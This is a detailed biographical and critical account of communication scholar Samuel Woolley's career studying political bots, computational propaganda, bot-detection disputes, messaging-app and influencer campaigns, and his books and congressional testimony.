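# Samuel Woolley: career and work on computational propaganda

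## Education and first research on political bots, 2009–2016

Samuel Woolley is an American communication scholar who studies how people use bots, influencers, messaging apps and artificial intelligence to manipulate public opinion. Since 2024 he has held the William S. Dietrich II Endowed Chair of Disinformation Studies at the University of Pittsburgh.

Several terms recur throughout Woolley's work. A bot is a software program that runs a task automatically, such as scanning financial databases for market trends, and a social bot runs a social media account. A political bot is a social bot that someone uses to influence political discussion, for instance by retweeting everything a candidate posts so that the posts look more popular than they are. The material it spreads may be accurate. Computational propaganda is a wider term for the use of automation, algorithms and human operators to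 manipulate public opinion online, as when one person sets a thousand accounts to repeat a hashtag until Twitter lists it as a trend and reporters write about it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, often without bots. An example is an invented notice with the wrong election date. A voter who believes the notice and forwards it is spreading misinformation, because the voter doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

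### From anthropology to the people who build bots

Woolley earned a BA in anthropology from the University of San Diego in 2009, an MA in cultural studies from Claremont Graduate University in 2011 and a PhD in communication from the University of Washington in 2018, according to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The Oxford Internet Institute's staff profile, *Sam Woolley*, also lists the first two degrees, and the University of Washington's library holds his PhD dissertation. A $23,500 Ahmanson Foundation fellowship supported him at Claremont. As a student, he gave conference papers on propaganda and nueva trova, the Cuban song movement, in 2009 and on his ethnography of migrant workers in 2011.

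Woolley came to study bots later, and somewhat by accident. In *Sam Woolley*, a March 2018 interview for the PBS documentary series Frontline, he said that he joined the Washington doctoral program in 2013 with an interest in media literacy. He had worked as an organizing fellow on an Obama campaign. During that campaign, the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, he had noticed suspect accounts on Facebook and Twitter and guessed that people made them to sell things. At Washington he was in a class with Philip Howard and asked him whether bots were worth studying. Howard had held a small National Science Foundation grant in 2011 to study social computing and political transition in Tunisia, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *ERC COMPROP Description of the Action* (2015). Howard became Woolley's closest collaborator and chaired his dissertation committee.

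In his dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), Woolley traces his use of participant observation (joining in the life of the group under study) to his training in anthropology, and his interest in the people who produce media to cultural studies. He wanted to meet the people who made bots. He told Frontline that this took months, until one or two hackers agreed to talk and others followed. Computer scientists had begun studying the subject a few years earlier, but they mostly collected posts from the accounts and looked for patterns that revealed automation. People still confuse the two kinds of work. In 2016, a Clinton campaign worker in Detroit told Woolley that he couldn't help with research on computer science, and only started talking once Woolley explained that he was a social scientist.

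Interviews can show what bot builders intended and how they worked, which posts alone may not reveal. Some builders told Woolley, for example, that they left accounts without pictures or followers because the accounts only had to get Twitter's algorithm to list a hashtag as trending, not convince readers. But researchers cannot use forty-odd interviews to count the bots on a platform or determine whether any voter changed her mind. Builders who agree to talk after a contact introduces them may also differ from those who do not talk, and builders have reasons to exaggerate.

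Analysis of accounts can measure volume, timing and who retweets whom across millions of posts, but it rarely identifies the owner, and the label "bot" is often a guess. Bolsover and Howard (2018), in *Chinese computational propaganda*, ran the 100 busiest accounts in a collection of tweets about China through BotOrNot, a detection program from Indiana University. Twenty-two scored below 50 percent, the usual threshold for suspicion, yet several of these sent every tweet through automation services and were clearly bots. Other accounts are hard to classify. After Woolley and his Oxford colleagues reported on automated accounts, an American developer whose account tweeted nearly every second wrote to object that he was a person who used software.

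### The Washington projects

From 2013 to 2016 Woolley was a research associate on the Digital Activism Research Project at the University of Washington. The National Science Foundation, the U.S. Institute of Peace and a research group at Intel supported Howard's work on digital activism and related subjects, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *FORUM Q&A*. No entry in Woolley's publication list mentions the project by name, and his own research soon moved to bots. In 2014 his department gave him $500 for fieldwork on the people who make them.

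A much larger grant followed from the National Science Foundation, which awarded the University of Washington $218,825 for a project that ran from September 15, 2014 to August 31, 2016. Woolley's CV lists the same sum and years. CPS-VO's *EAGER*, a page in an online research archive, gives the project's title as "Computational Propaganda and The Production/Detection of Bots." EAGER is the foundation's label for early-stage exploratory work. The researchers planned to start with fieldwork in several countries among consultants and programmers hired to make bots, then build a database of political incidents involving bots, and finally use what they had learned to make better detection tools. They expected political bots to appear mostly during international crises, in the service of governments in trouble, an expectation that fits the 2016 American election poorly.

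The principal investigator's name is blank in both of these copies of the award record. Woolley, then starting his second year as a doctoral student, lists himself as project manager and co-author of the proposal. He told Frontline that Howard was busy with a book on the internet of things and "kind of left me to my own devices." Woolley used the fieldwork in his dissertation and the database in an article, "Automating power." His CV lists no detection tool from these years.

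A private donor, the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, gave the department another $80,000 for a project on political bots around the South China Sea in 2015–2016. Woolley oversaw a team of five, which produced a workshop, two software training programs and a white paper.

### Two early articles and a claim to two terms

Woolley and Howard first wrote about bots for general readers. In December 2014, TechPresident published their short essay *Bad News Bots*, which named thirteen countries where political actors had used bots, including Russia, Mexico, Britain and the United States.

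For *Automating power* (2016), published in the online journal First Monday, Woolley collected media articles about political bots and coded the events in them for how people had used the bots, what the bots could do and the history of their use. Bolsover and Howard describe the sample as 48 English-language newspaper reports. In these reports, bots in authoritarian countries tended to demobilize the opposition and spread pro-government messages, while politicians in countries with a longer history of democracy generally used them only to pad their follower counts.

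This contrast has not held up well, probably in large part because of the sample. Newspaper reports cover only the bots that journalists notice, and English-language papers cover some countries much more than others. Bolsover and Howard checked China directly. They found little automation in 1.5 million comments on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service. They found a great deal in 1.1 million tweets about China, but it came from opponents of the Chinese state, and they found no pro-state automation. Woolley also found bots that attacked candidates and journalists in his own fieldwork in the United States, which goes well beyond padding. "Automating power" was a reasonable first inventory, but 48 press reports were too few to support a general rule about regimes.

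The second article, *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016), introduces a special section of the International Journal of Communication that grew out of a workshop in Fukuoka, Japan. (Woolley's CV lists the title with "automated" instead of "autonomous.") The article reports no data of its own. It defines computational propaganda as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" used to manipulate public opinion, and political bots as algorithms that learn from and mimic real people for the same purpose.

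Neither definition quite fits what Woolley heard from bot builders. Many bots learn nothing and simply retweet. The first definition also omits the human operators. By 2017 Woolley and Howard had revised it to cover algorithms, automation and "human curation" that distribute misleading information, which included the operators but excluded propaganda that happens to be true. In the article, they also cite an estimate that bots make up nearly 50 percent of online traffic, but they note that most bots do chores such as collecting information from web pages, so the figure is weak evidence about politics.

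Woolley and Howard's argument about method has held up better. They wanted researchers to combine observation of designers with large-scale data analysis, which they call network ethnography. They also rejected the demand that every study identify technology as the clear cause of a social effect, and preferred to ask what a technology allows people to do and what it prevents. This choice is defensible, but it leaves open whether bots change anyone's opinion. In the same special section, Murthy and colleagues came closer to that question by launching Twitter accounts, some with bot support. They concluded that a bot campaign needs substantial social connections, time and money to succeed.

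Woolley told Frontline that he and Howard came up with the term "computational propaganda" and that their team came up with "political bot." He repeated the claim about "political bot" in an interview with Mark Frauenfelder for the Institute for the Future, a California think tank (Frauenfelder, in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*).

The evidence for crediting Woolley with the term "computational propaganda" is decent, since the phrase appears in the title of the 2014 grant, two years before the article that defined it. The evidence is weaker for "political bot". Woolley used it in the titles of a conference paper and a book chapter in 2014, but it is an obvious pairing of two ordinary words, and the evidence that nobody used it earlier is his own statement. Computer scientists had already described the phenomenon, identifying bots in American politics as early as 2010, and Woolley's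 chapter *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020) cites the older label "astroturf content" alongside his own. It seems safe to credit him and Howard with defining both terms for communication research, but not with more than that.

### Fellowships

Woolley held three fellowships that overlapped with the Washington projects. In 2014–2015, he was a research fellow at the Center for Media, Data, and Society at Central European University in Budapest, where Howard also held a post. He thanks the center in his dissertation for stretching his thinking, but his CV does not link any publication to it.

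Woolley was the first "provocateur-in-residence" at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. His CV dates the position to 2015 in one entry and 2014 in another, but 2015 is more likely because the workshop he organized and the talk he gave there are both dated that year. The talk, *Understanding the Political Use of Social Bots*, presented a global dataset of bot events and material from his fieldwork. The week-long workshop brought together academics, policy makers, journalists, artists and writers. It led to a series of short essays on the institute's blog and to "How to think about bots: A botifesto," which Woolley wrote with danah boyd, Meredith Broussard and others for the technology site Motherboard in February 2016. The novelist Bruce Sterling featured the botifesto in Wired the same month.

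Woolley was a fellow at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab from 2015 to 2018, which led him to legal research. The work most likely to have come out of the fellowship is "Campaign bots and the law," a 2018 article on automation and campaign finance that he wrote with Howard and Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-founder of the lab. An earlier version went to a Yale Law School conference in 2016.

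### The dissertation

Woolley did the fieldwork for his dissertation during the 2016 presidential campaign. By then, he and Howard had also founded the Computational Propaganda Project at Oxford. The National Science Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the European Research Council funded parts of the research. Woolley asked who made and used political bots and computational propaganda during the election, and what impact the builders believed they had.

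Woolley did fieldwork from February 2016 until shortly after the November vote. He knocked on doors for Bernie Sanders in New York, called and texted voters for Hillary Clinton in Detroit, and went twice to Donald Trump's campaign headquarters, where staff turned him away. At a sparsely attended meetup in a Manhattan tech store, he heard Cambridge Analytica, then little known, describe its "behavioral analytics" for Ted Cruz. He took screenshots of bot accounts, because platforms or owners often deleted them, and interviewed more than 40 people under pseudonyms. A few of the interviews he quotes date from 2015 and 2017.

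Woolley organizes the results around three groups, with a concept for each. The concept for the campaigns is manufacturing consensus, his term for creating the illusion that a person or idea is popular so that it gains real support. He later used the phrase as a book title. Bots follow a candidate and retweet the candidate's posts, which raises the follower and retweet counts. The candidate then cites these numbers, news outlets repeat them, and real people may begin to support a candidate who looks popular. Trump cited his follower counts as evidence of support, while one outside audit classified nearly half of his Twitter followers as fake. Press reports gave a similarly high share for Clinton. Woolley could not establish whether either campaign bought bots. His informants suggested that any such purchase would go through subcontractors, whose spending the Federal Election Commission does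 not track in detail.

Journalists used bots to write simple stories, sort through data and post updates while the reporters did something else. Woolley calls these bots "information radiators." Bot makers and trolls also targeted Jewish reporters under the hashtag #thelist, and Woolley judges that they partly succeeded in silencing coverage of anti-Semitism.

The third group, "digital constituents," consists of citizens who ran political bots but had no direct tie to a campaign or news organization. One of them, a retired software engineer in the Midwest whom Woolley calls Olaf, said he ran several thousand Twitter accounts from his house in the hope of becoming a television pundit. Woolley saw several of these accounts. Most of the others ran between ten and two hundred. Studying these people led Woolley to the idea of the bot as a proxy, which acts for its maker but can also do things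 its maker never intended. His standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist messages after Twitter users fed them to it.

Woolley writes that the dissertation is neither reproducible nor generalizable, and that it makes no causal inferences. But he does make causal claims in the chapter on campaigns. He writes that bots gave Trump an appearance of legitimacy and popularity that "undoubtedly had effect throughout his campaign," and he counts them among the efforts that won Trump the election. The interviews and fieldwork could not support either claim. The dissertation is much stronger on what bot builders did and why than on the effects of their work.

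## Research director at Oxford and the Institute for the Future, 2015–2019

### How the Oxford project began

The Computational Propaganda Project at the Oxford Internet Institute grew out of the Washington bot research and began in 2015, when Howard's five-year grant from the European Research Council started. Some biographies date the project to 2013, which is too early but fits the start of Woolley's work with Howard, which he described in *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, a 2023 Tech Policy Press podcast interview. In his CV, Woolley gives the project's budget as €1,980,112 over five years, names the Ford Foundation as a second funder, and dates his time as director of research to 2015–2017.

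Woolley's titles look inconsistent because some describe his job at the university and others his role in the project. The Oxford Internet Institute's staff profile lists him as a research assistant from September 2016 to August 2017 and then as a research associate until November 2019, though its heading, "Former Research Assistant", is out of date. Within the project he was director of research, the title used on the project's website and in *Dr Samuel Woolley*, a profile by Green Templeton College, Oxford, where he is a common room member. He managed a team of eight or more researchers. In 2015 and much of 2016 he probably did this as a Washington doctoral student, since a project paper from November 2016 still lists Washington as his affiliation.

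The same paper lists Howard as principal investigator of both the European grant and the earlier National Science Foundation grant, so he held the money and the formal responsibility. Woolley's claim to be a co-founder seems fair, because he worked on the project from the start and, by his own account, co-wrote the European proposal, though he was clearly the junior founder. In the proposal, which the Oxford Internet Institute has published, Howard promised research on how people use bots and how propaganda affects social movements. He also warned that identifying bots and measuring their impact were among the hardest problems in the field, and the project later had trouble with both.

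### The nine-country study

The project's largest early study came out in June 2017. *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017) summarizes its case studies of Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Poland, Russia, Taiwan, Ukraine and the United States. Twelve researchers, chosen for their languages and local knowledge, all asked whether computational propaganda was present in a country, what forms it took and how it affected public life. But each team chose its own methods, including interviews, participant observation, and analysis of news coverage and of posts on seven platforms.

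The amount of evidence varied widely by country. The American team had 17 million tweets and 15 interviews. The Taiwanese study used 10 interviews, 49,541 comments and replies to a message from the president, and 1,396 tweets. The Russian and Ukrainian studies included no interviews. Woolley and Howard report 65 interviewees in total, but the country figures in their table add up to 70.

Highly automated accounts produced about 45 percent of the Twitter activity in the Russian sample. In Poland a tiny number of right-wing accounts produced 20 percent of political content on Twitter, and the researchers found an industry that made and managed fake accounts. In Germany bots played a marginal role, although false stories circulated widely. Canadian parties used bots, but so did people trying to improve journalism and public information. Attacks on Taiwan's president combined automated accounts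 with human ones, and the researchers concluded that propaganda from mainland China was heavily coordinated but not fully automated. Woolley and Howard concluded from cases like this one that the most powerful campaigns use bots and human trolls together.

This variety is the most useful result of the study, and it is evidence against the idea that armies of bots do the same thing everywhere. But the percentages can't be used to rank countries, because the teams sampled different events, years and platforms. Woolley and Howard also call computational propaganda one of the most powerful tools against democracy, but the case studies contain a lot of evidence of activity and much less of its effects.

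### The American case

Woolley wrote the American study, *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (2017), with Douglas Guilbeault of the University of Pennsylvania. The study combines campaign fieldwork that Woolley also used in his dissertation with a network analysis of tweets. Woolley and Guilbeault ask whether bots could influence the flow of political information on Twitter, a narrower question than whether bots changed votes.

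During the fieldwork, in May 2016, a Republican National Committee employee whom Woolley calls Jane told him that using bots was a common tactic "in both presidential campaigns and lower down the ladder." She considered it a waste of money because "likes and retweets don't equal votes." Several contractors who worked on digital campaigns shared her doubts.

Woolley and Guilbeault also describe a network that the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini exposed in April 2016. Ruffini published a spreadsheet of nearly 500 accounts, most of which had no followers and copied one another's messages. They had sent nearly 2 million tweets in a month, including 400,000 about Trump. Some urged people who had received automated calls from Ted Cruz's campaign to report Cruz to the Federal Communications Commission. Many of the accounts disappeared or went quiet soon after Ruffini shared the list, and nobody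 established who ran them.

For the network analysis, Woolley and Guilbeault collected about 17 million tweets by 1,798,127 users between November 1 and 11, 2016. They ran the accounts through BotOrNot, a detection program that scores an account on more than 1,000 features such as its timing, language and contacts, and labeled every account that scored above 0.5 a bot. They were able to classify 157,504 users and labeled 15,805 of them, or 10 percent, as bots. They could not classify the rest, 91 percent of all users in the sample, and attributed this to private profiles and deleted accounts.

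They then tested whether the suspected bots had reached the center of the conversation. Their main measure was k-core decomposition, which peels a network in layers. They counted two accounts as connected if they had retweeted each other. The first round removes every account with only one connection, then any account left with only one as a result, until no such accounts remain. The next round does the same for accounts with two connections, and so on. Accounts that remain in the tenth core each have at least ten connections to other accounts in that core. The largest connected group had 38,306 users, including 3,517 suspected bots, and nearly a third of these bots were in the tenth core or higher.

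A second measure, betweenness centrality, counts how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others, where information is likely to pass through it. On this measure, 204 suspected bots scored above the average for all users. Woolley and Guilbeault also compared the largest groups of bots that retweeted each other under each candidate's hashtags, which had 944 members for Trump and 264 for Clinton. In the Trump group, two accounts that had both exchanged retweets with a third were more likely to exchange retweets with each other than they would be in a randomly generated network. Woolley and Guilbeault read this as a sign of coordination, but human supporters of a candidate cluster in this way too, so the comparison with random networks is a weak test.

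Some of the other numbers are also questionable. Woolley and Guilbeault report that 15,904 people retweeted 695 bots, and that each bot had about two human retweeters on average. If each of those people retweeted at least one bot, the average must be at least about 23. One of the most retweeted accounts they classed as bots was @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's account. Woolley and Guilbeault warn that BotOrNot often mistakes organizations' accounts for bots, and give @BarackObama as an example.

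Even with perfect labels, the analysis would reveal little about votes. Being in the core meant that an account exchanged retweets with other well-connected accounts. Woolley and Guilbeault did not measure how many voters saw such an account's posts, whether those voters believed them, or whether anyone voted differently or stayed home as a result. They leave the effects on political behavior to future research, yet they also suggest that bots may have been "a key player" in helping social media tip the election to Trump, a suggestion their data can't support.

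Oxford University Press published the nine cases as a book, *Computational Propaganda*, which Woolley and Howard edited. The project's page at the Oxford Internet Institute lists it under October 19, 2018. Each country has its own chapter, and the editors added a conclusion. The American chapter, *United States* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2018), addresses the same question as the working paper with the same two methods, so it depends on BotOrNot in the same way.

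### The dispute over identifying bots

The project also used a much simpler test. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with an election hashtag, or at least 450 times over the nine-day sample (November 1 to 9). Only 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts met this threshold, but they produced almost 18 percent of the 18.9 million tweets. They sent about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton tweet.

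These figures work out to about 90 tweets a day for the average flagged account, which a committed person could manage by retweeting. The top 20 accounts averaged over 1,300 a day, which is hard to explain without software. Pro-Trump hashtags drew almost three times as much traffic overall as pro-Clinton ones, so a large part of the five-to-one gap would exist even if both sides had automated equally. Flagged accounts produced 23 percent of the pro-Trump traffic and 14 percent of the pro-Clinton traffic, a smaller but real difference. The researchers also inferred support from hashtags alone, so a critic who wrote #Trump counted as pro-Trump.

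Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology, and the data journalist Michael Kreil became the best-known critics of this kind of research. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a statement for a German parliamentary commission on AI, Gallwitz (2020) calls the 50-tweet threshold arbitrary and credits Howard with popularizing it. He points out that countless people exceed it, among them the member of parliament Johannes Kahrs and the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann. He goes much further in describing the belief that social bots manipulate public opinion as a conspiracy theory.

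The two critics tested mainly BotOrNot, by then renamed Botometer. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that in April 2018 the program gave 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. They also checked by hand 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. They found that 116 belonged to people or organizations and showed no sign of automation, while the other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of Dutch job openings. They found no bots in a sample of 109 flagged followers of German political parties.

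They also argue that counting bots this way is circular. An ideal classifier labels an account with features x a bot when

p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human).

Here p(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, and the other two terms are the probabilities that a bot or a human would show those features. The classifier needs an assumed value for the share of bots before it can label any account, but that share is what the researcher wants to find out. Moving the cutoff score changes the assumption and therefore the estimate. The scores of bots and humans overlap heavily, which makes the problem worse.

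In their American case study, Woolley and Guilbeault classified ten percent of the users in their sample as bots, but a sample with no bots could have given the same result. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an earlier newspaper article, Gallwitz and Kreil estimated that the program wrongly flagged around ten percent of people in almost any group they tried. The versions of the program and the groups of users differed, so the match doesn't prove that Woolley and Guilbeault's bots were people, but the ten percent figure is not good evidence of bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, likewise concluded that most studies using the program would count many humans as bots and many bots as humans.

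The critics' strongest claim, that they have yet to see one credible malicious social bot, is less convincing. They mostly inspected accounts that still existed, and Twitter deletes bots. They didn't check the accounts that the program had rated human, or the Oxford project's 2016 sample. Gallwitz also defines social bots narrowly, as accounts that interact with users automatically, pretend to be real people and try to manipulate opinion. He excludes a network of about 70 fake accounts that praised homeopathy, because they didn't interact automatically with real users. Ruffini's list is at least a serious candidate for a malicious botnet, and Woolley saw accounts whose owner told him they were automated. However, Woolley gave his informants pseudonyms, so nobody else can check those accounts.

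The project conceded part of the objection in advance. Kollanyi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that very active people might reach 50 tweets a day and that some of the flagged accounts were probably not bots. They preferred the phrase "highly automated accounts" and argued that the threshold caught accounts that were likely to be automated. But in the same paper they dropped this caution and wrote that "political bot activity reached an all-time high." Samantha Bradshaw, another project member, admitted in First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* that researchers used different definitions and that the result was "very messy."

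First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing* offered an outside defense of the threshold. It argued that spreading posts across many accounts costs a manipulator much more than posting heavily from a few, so very active accounts are a sensible place to start looking. This is a good argument for using the threshold to pick accounts for inspection, but not for counting every account above it as automated.

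The threshold also misses bots. Woolley and Howard reported active bot networks that fell below it, and "sleeper bots" that had tweeted only a few times but had other suspicious features. Classifying accounts as sleeper bots is risky because many ordinary people open an account, post twice and lose interest. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer often flagged such people as bots.

Woolley's findings from this period depend on these methods to different degrees. As a measure of automation, the five-to-one ratio depends on the 50-tweet rule. The share of bots in the American network, their place in its core and the size of the two botnets depend on BotOrNot. The finding that about 0.1 percent of accounts produced 18 percent of the election tweets depends on neither method, because it holds whether people or programs ran the accounts. Woolley's account of why people build bots, and of how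 campaigns use them for what he calls manufacturing consensus, is based on interviews and observation. Errors in bot detection don't affect it, though interviews have their own problems.

### The Digital Intelligence Lab

In 2017 Woolley founded the Digital Intelligence Lab at the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto and directed it until 2019. Berkeley Ideas' *Samuel Woolley*, a 2018 speaker biography, describes the lab's work as publicly accessible research that combined social and computer science. Woolley led the research and writing, raised money and managed ten fellows, researchers and staff.

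He puts the lab's budget at $700,000 a year and names the Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Open Society Foundations as its funders. The grants he itemizes for 2018–2019 total only $528,000: $180,000 from Open Society, $150,000 from Hewlett, $148,000 from the New Venture Fund and $50,000 from Ford. The institute or earlier grants may have covered the difference.

The lab's publications focused more on the targets of online campaigns than the Oxford studies had. Woolley edited *State Sponsored Trolling* (2018), on governments that use disinformation as part of wider campaigns of digital harassment. With Katie Joseff he edited *Humanizing Computational Propaganda* (2019), nine case studies on disinformation and the 2018 midterm elections. The shift toward targets was sensible because researchers can ask people how harassment affected them without first determining whether a bot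 or a person sent each message.

The Ethical OS toolkit was meant for people who design technology. Woolley produced it with the game designer Jane McGonigal for the Institute for the Future and the Omidyar Network, and his CV dates it to 2019. He presented it in Austin that year under the title "How not to regret the things you build."

Woolley also worked for American government bodies in these years. He co-wrote a report on "cognitive immunity" for the institute and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, one on new influence technologies for the National Intelligence Council, and a primer on language-processing software for the U.S. Agency for International Development. In 2018 he and A. Hogan created a political bot, @Futurepolitica1, for an exhibition at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London.

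### Fellowships and the Jigsaw connection

Woolley also held outside fellowships that overlapped with these posts. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, gave him a $50,000 Belfer fellowship for 2018–2019. He and Joseff wrote a report for it on the online harassment of Jewish Americans during the 2018 midterms. The German Marshall Fund paid him $10,000 as a resident fellow in 2019 and published *Incubating Hate*, his study with Roya Pakzad and Nick Monaco of Islamophobia on the social network Gab. UC Berkeley's Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society hosted him as a visiting scholar in 2018–2019. He gave a talk there on propaganda and technology design, but his CV lists no publication under the center's name.

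Woolley's fellowship at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, raises a question about his independence. Jigsaw paid him $50,000 in 2016–2017 to study government-sponsored hate mobs and bots. He wrote the report *State of the Bots* for it with Howard and Samantha Shorey, and edited *A Taxonomy of Social Media Bots*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns YouTube, and in the same period Woolley was writing about how social media companies should change. In their 2017 summary, for example, he and Howard urged these companies to "significantly redesign themselves."

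Woolley disclosed the fellowship, which appears in his CV, on the Oxford project's website and in *Samuel Woolley*, his staff profile at the Institute for the Future. The direct conflict of interest was fairly small at the time, because the seven platforms in the nine-country study did not include YouTube. It would be a larger concern for work on Google's own products. According to CNN's headline about the Gab study, for instance, the site's Islamophobic content drew on YouTube and Twitter, but that study came out two years after the fellowship ended.

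## The Texas laboratory and three books, 2019–2024

### Posts and funding

Woolley moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2019 as an assistant professor in the School of Journalism and Media, with a courtesy appointment in the School of Information. According to his CV, he became an associate professor in 2024, the year he left for Pittsburgh. A UT Austin profile page still lists him as an assistant professor, probably because it is out of date.

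In 2019 he also founded the Propaganda Research Lab at the university's Center for Media Engagement. Woolley describes a team of "28 plus researchers" and names the National Science Foundation, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Miami Foundation as funders. He puts the lab's own funding at $1,789,690, or $4,289,690 with a Knight grant shared with the rest of the center. The larger figure overstates the lab's size, because Natalie Stroud led the Knight project and Woolley supervised only $416,666 of the grant.

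Woolley lists himself as principal investigator on grants totaling $1,848,886, about $59,000 more than the total he gives for the lab. Open Society gave $720,000 of this, Omidyar $685,000 and the Miami Foundation $443,886. The $218,804 from the National Science Foundation came through the University of Washington for a project on online literacy in underserved communities.

### Messaging apps, influencers and location data

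The lab mostly studied propaganda that a bot detector would miss. In Woolley's account, platforms did little about bots in the early 2010s and later deleted many more of them. Some operators responded by buying old accounts with a history of human use, or by logging in once a month to post by hand. Others relied more on sock puppets (fake accounts that people run manually) or paid real people to post. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda* (2023), Woolley called coordinated influencers "almost the next logical step" after bots.

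Researchers cannot collect posts in bulk from encrypted messaging apps as they once did from Twitter, so Woolley's preference for interviews became more of an advantage. The lab's main comparison, of India, Mexico and the United States, appeared in a 2020 report called "Encrypted propaganda" and a 2022 journal article on "cascade logic" in chat apps.

Woolley described the lab's Indian interviews to Tech Policy Press. The interviewees included people who worked for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Many were volunteers known as IT yoddhas, or warriors, who used racks of cell phones to post in WhatsApp groups they had joined. WhatsApp had limited how often a user could forward a message to try to slow disinformation. The interviewees said the limit helped the BJP. The party already had people in what they said were millions of groups and didn't need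 to forward messages, while a new party would have to build the same network without mass forwarding.

This is probably the lab's most interesting finding about messaging apps, because it identifies a way that a safety measure could protect the biggest propagandist. But it comes from people with a motive to exaggerate their party's reach. Woolley did not say in the podcast how many people were interviewed, and nobody outside the groups can easily check the figure of millions. The interviews show what the operators believed about the forwarding limit, and testing their claim would require comparing how far the BJP's and its rivals' messages traveled before and after it.

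The influencer research began with a 2020 report by Anastasia Goodwin, Katie Joseff and Woolley on campaigns that paid "regular people" to post during the American election. It led to a 2023 article in the International Journal of Communication. The lab was particularly interested in nano-influencers, whom Woolley defines as people with fewer than about 10,000 followers. They reach fewer people than celebrities, but he thinks they have more psychological influence because their following is more specific. He told Tech Policy Press that campaigns gave them scripts and hashtags, so that many apparently independent users posted the same message.

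Woolley argues that paid influencers are harder to regulate than bots. A platform can delete an automated account without much worry about free speech, but a paid influencer is a real person who may also believe the message. Campaigns often pay influencers outside the platform, so the platform has no record of the payment, and American disclosure rules for paid political posts are unclear. This part of the argument seems right, but the claim about psychological influence is much less well supported, because learning how a campaign recruits and instructs influencers doesn't show how followers respond. A better test would show the same message to two similar groups, one through a nano-influencer and the other through an ordinary campaign advertisement.

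Location data was the lab's third main subject. Open Society paid $180,000 for a project on political geofencing, in which a campaign draws a boundary around a place, such as a church or a protest, and sends messages to phones that enter it. Another $200,000 funded work on location, surveillance and propaganda. The main journal article from this research, published in 2024, is about how digital strategists perceive location data, so it too covers the people who send the messages rather than the voters who receive them.

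### The 2022 House testimony

Much of the lab's later work was about propaganda aimed at immigrant and minority communities. The lab surveyed Cuban, Indian and Mexican Americans about politics on WhatsApp, and Woolley co-wrote two reports for the advocacy group Protect Democracy on electoral disinformation in communities of color.

On April 28, 2022, he testified on this subject by video to the Subcommittee on Elections of the Committee on House Administration. The committee's *A Growing Threat* lists him as one of five witnesses. Asked how campaigns single out communities of color, he said they often work by region, and gave the examples of Latinos in South Texas, Cuban Americans in Miami and Indian Americans in North Carolina. According to The Community Voice, he said campaigns tailor stories to each group's culture "so they are as potent as possible." Another witness, whose organization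 studies Latino opinion, wrote that disinformation was bad in English and worse in Spanish (Valencia, 2022).

Republican members objected on free speech grounds. In the Committee on House Administration's *Ranking Members Steil and Davis Deliver Remarks*, Bryan Steil argued that the answer to harmful speech is more speech, and Rodney Davis compared removing false posts to censorship in China, Cuba and Russia. Both also listed claims by Democrats that they considered false, so the two parties agreed that political falsehoods were common but disagreed about who should be allowed to judge them.

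That is a serious objection to having the government decide which posts are true, but a weaker one to the Honest Ads Act, which one Democrat defended at the hearing. The act would apply the rules for television and radio advertisements to online political ones, and a disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a message is true. Such a rule would also address Woolley's concern about paid influencers if it covered payments to them.

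### *The Reality Game* and *Bots*

Woolley published three books during the Texas years. *The Reality Game* (2020), written for general readers, is about how people already use new technologies to manipulate public opinion and what they might do next. Its subjects include deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people in video or audio) and virtual reality. Woolley mainly recommends that technology companies design for democracy and human rights from the start.

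In the book, Woolley also argues against relying on AI to police disinformation that AI helps to spread. MIT Technology Review ran an excerpt in January 2020 under a headline that called this approach a mistake. Woolley gave some reasons in later interviews. Detection programs look for signs such as posting on a schedule, and an operator can defeat some of them with one handwritten post a month. Paid influencers aren't automated. He also thinks the problem lies partly in platforms built to hold attention and sell advertising, which better detection would not change.

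These are good reasons not to depend on detection alone, but they don't make it useless. Woolley himself says that mass deletion of bots pushed operators toward sock puppets, which work on a smaller scale. Making propaganda slower and more expensive has some value, even if detection never stops it.

*The Reality Game* got more press than Woolley's academic books usually do. Kirkus, The Economist, the Texas Observer and the Austin Chronicle ran pieces connected with it, and British and Japanese publishers bought the rights. The Economist said in its headline that digital disinformation "is destroying society," a much stronger claim than Woolley's research could support.

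*Bots* (2022), which Woolley wrote with the researcher Nick Monaco, is a primer on how automated programs became part of the way information moves online. It treats bots as basic to the internet, used for maintenance, news and jokes as well as politics. It seems to have attracted less attention, since Woolley lists a Korean edition but no reviews.

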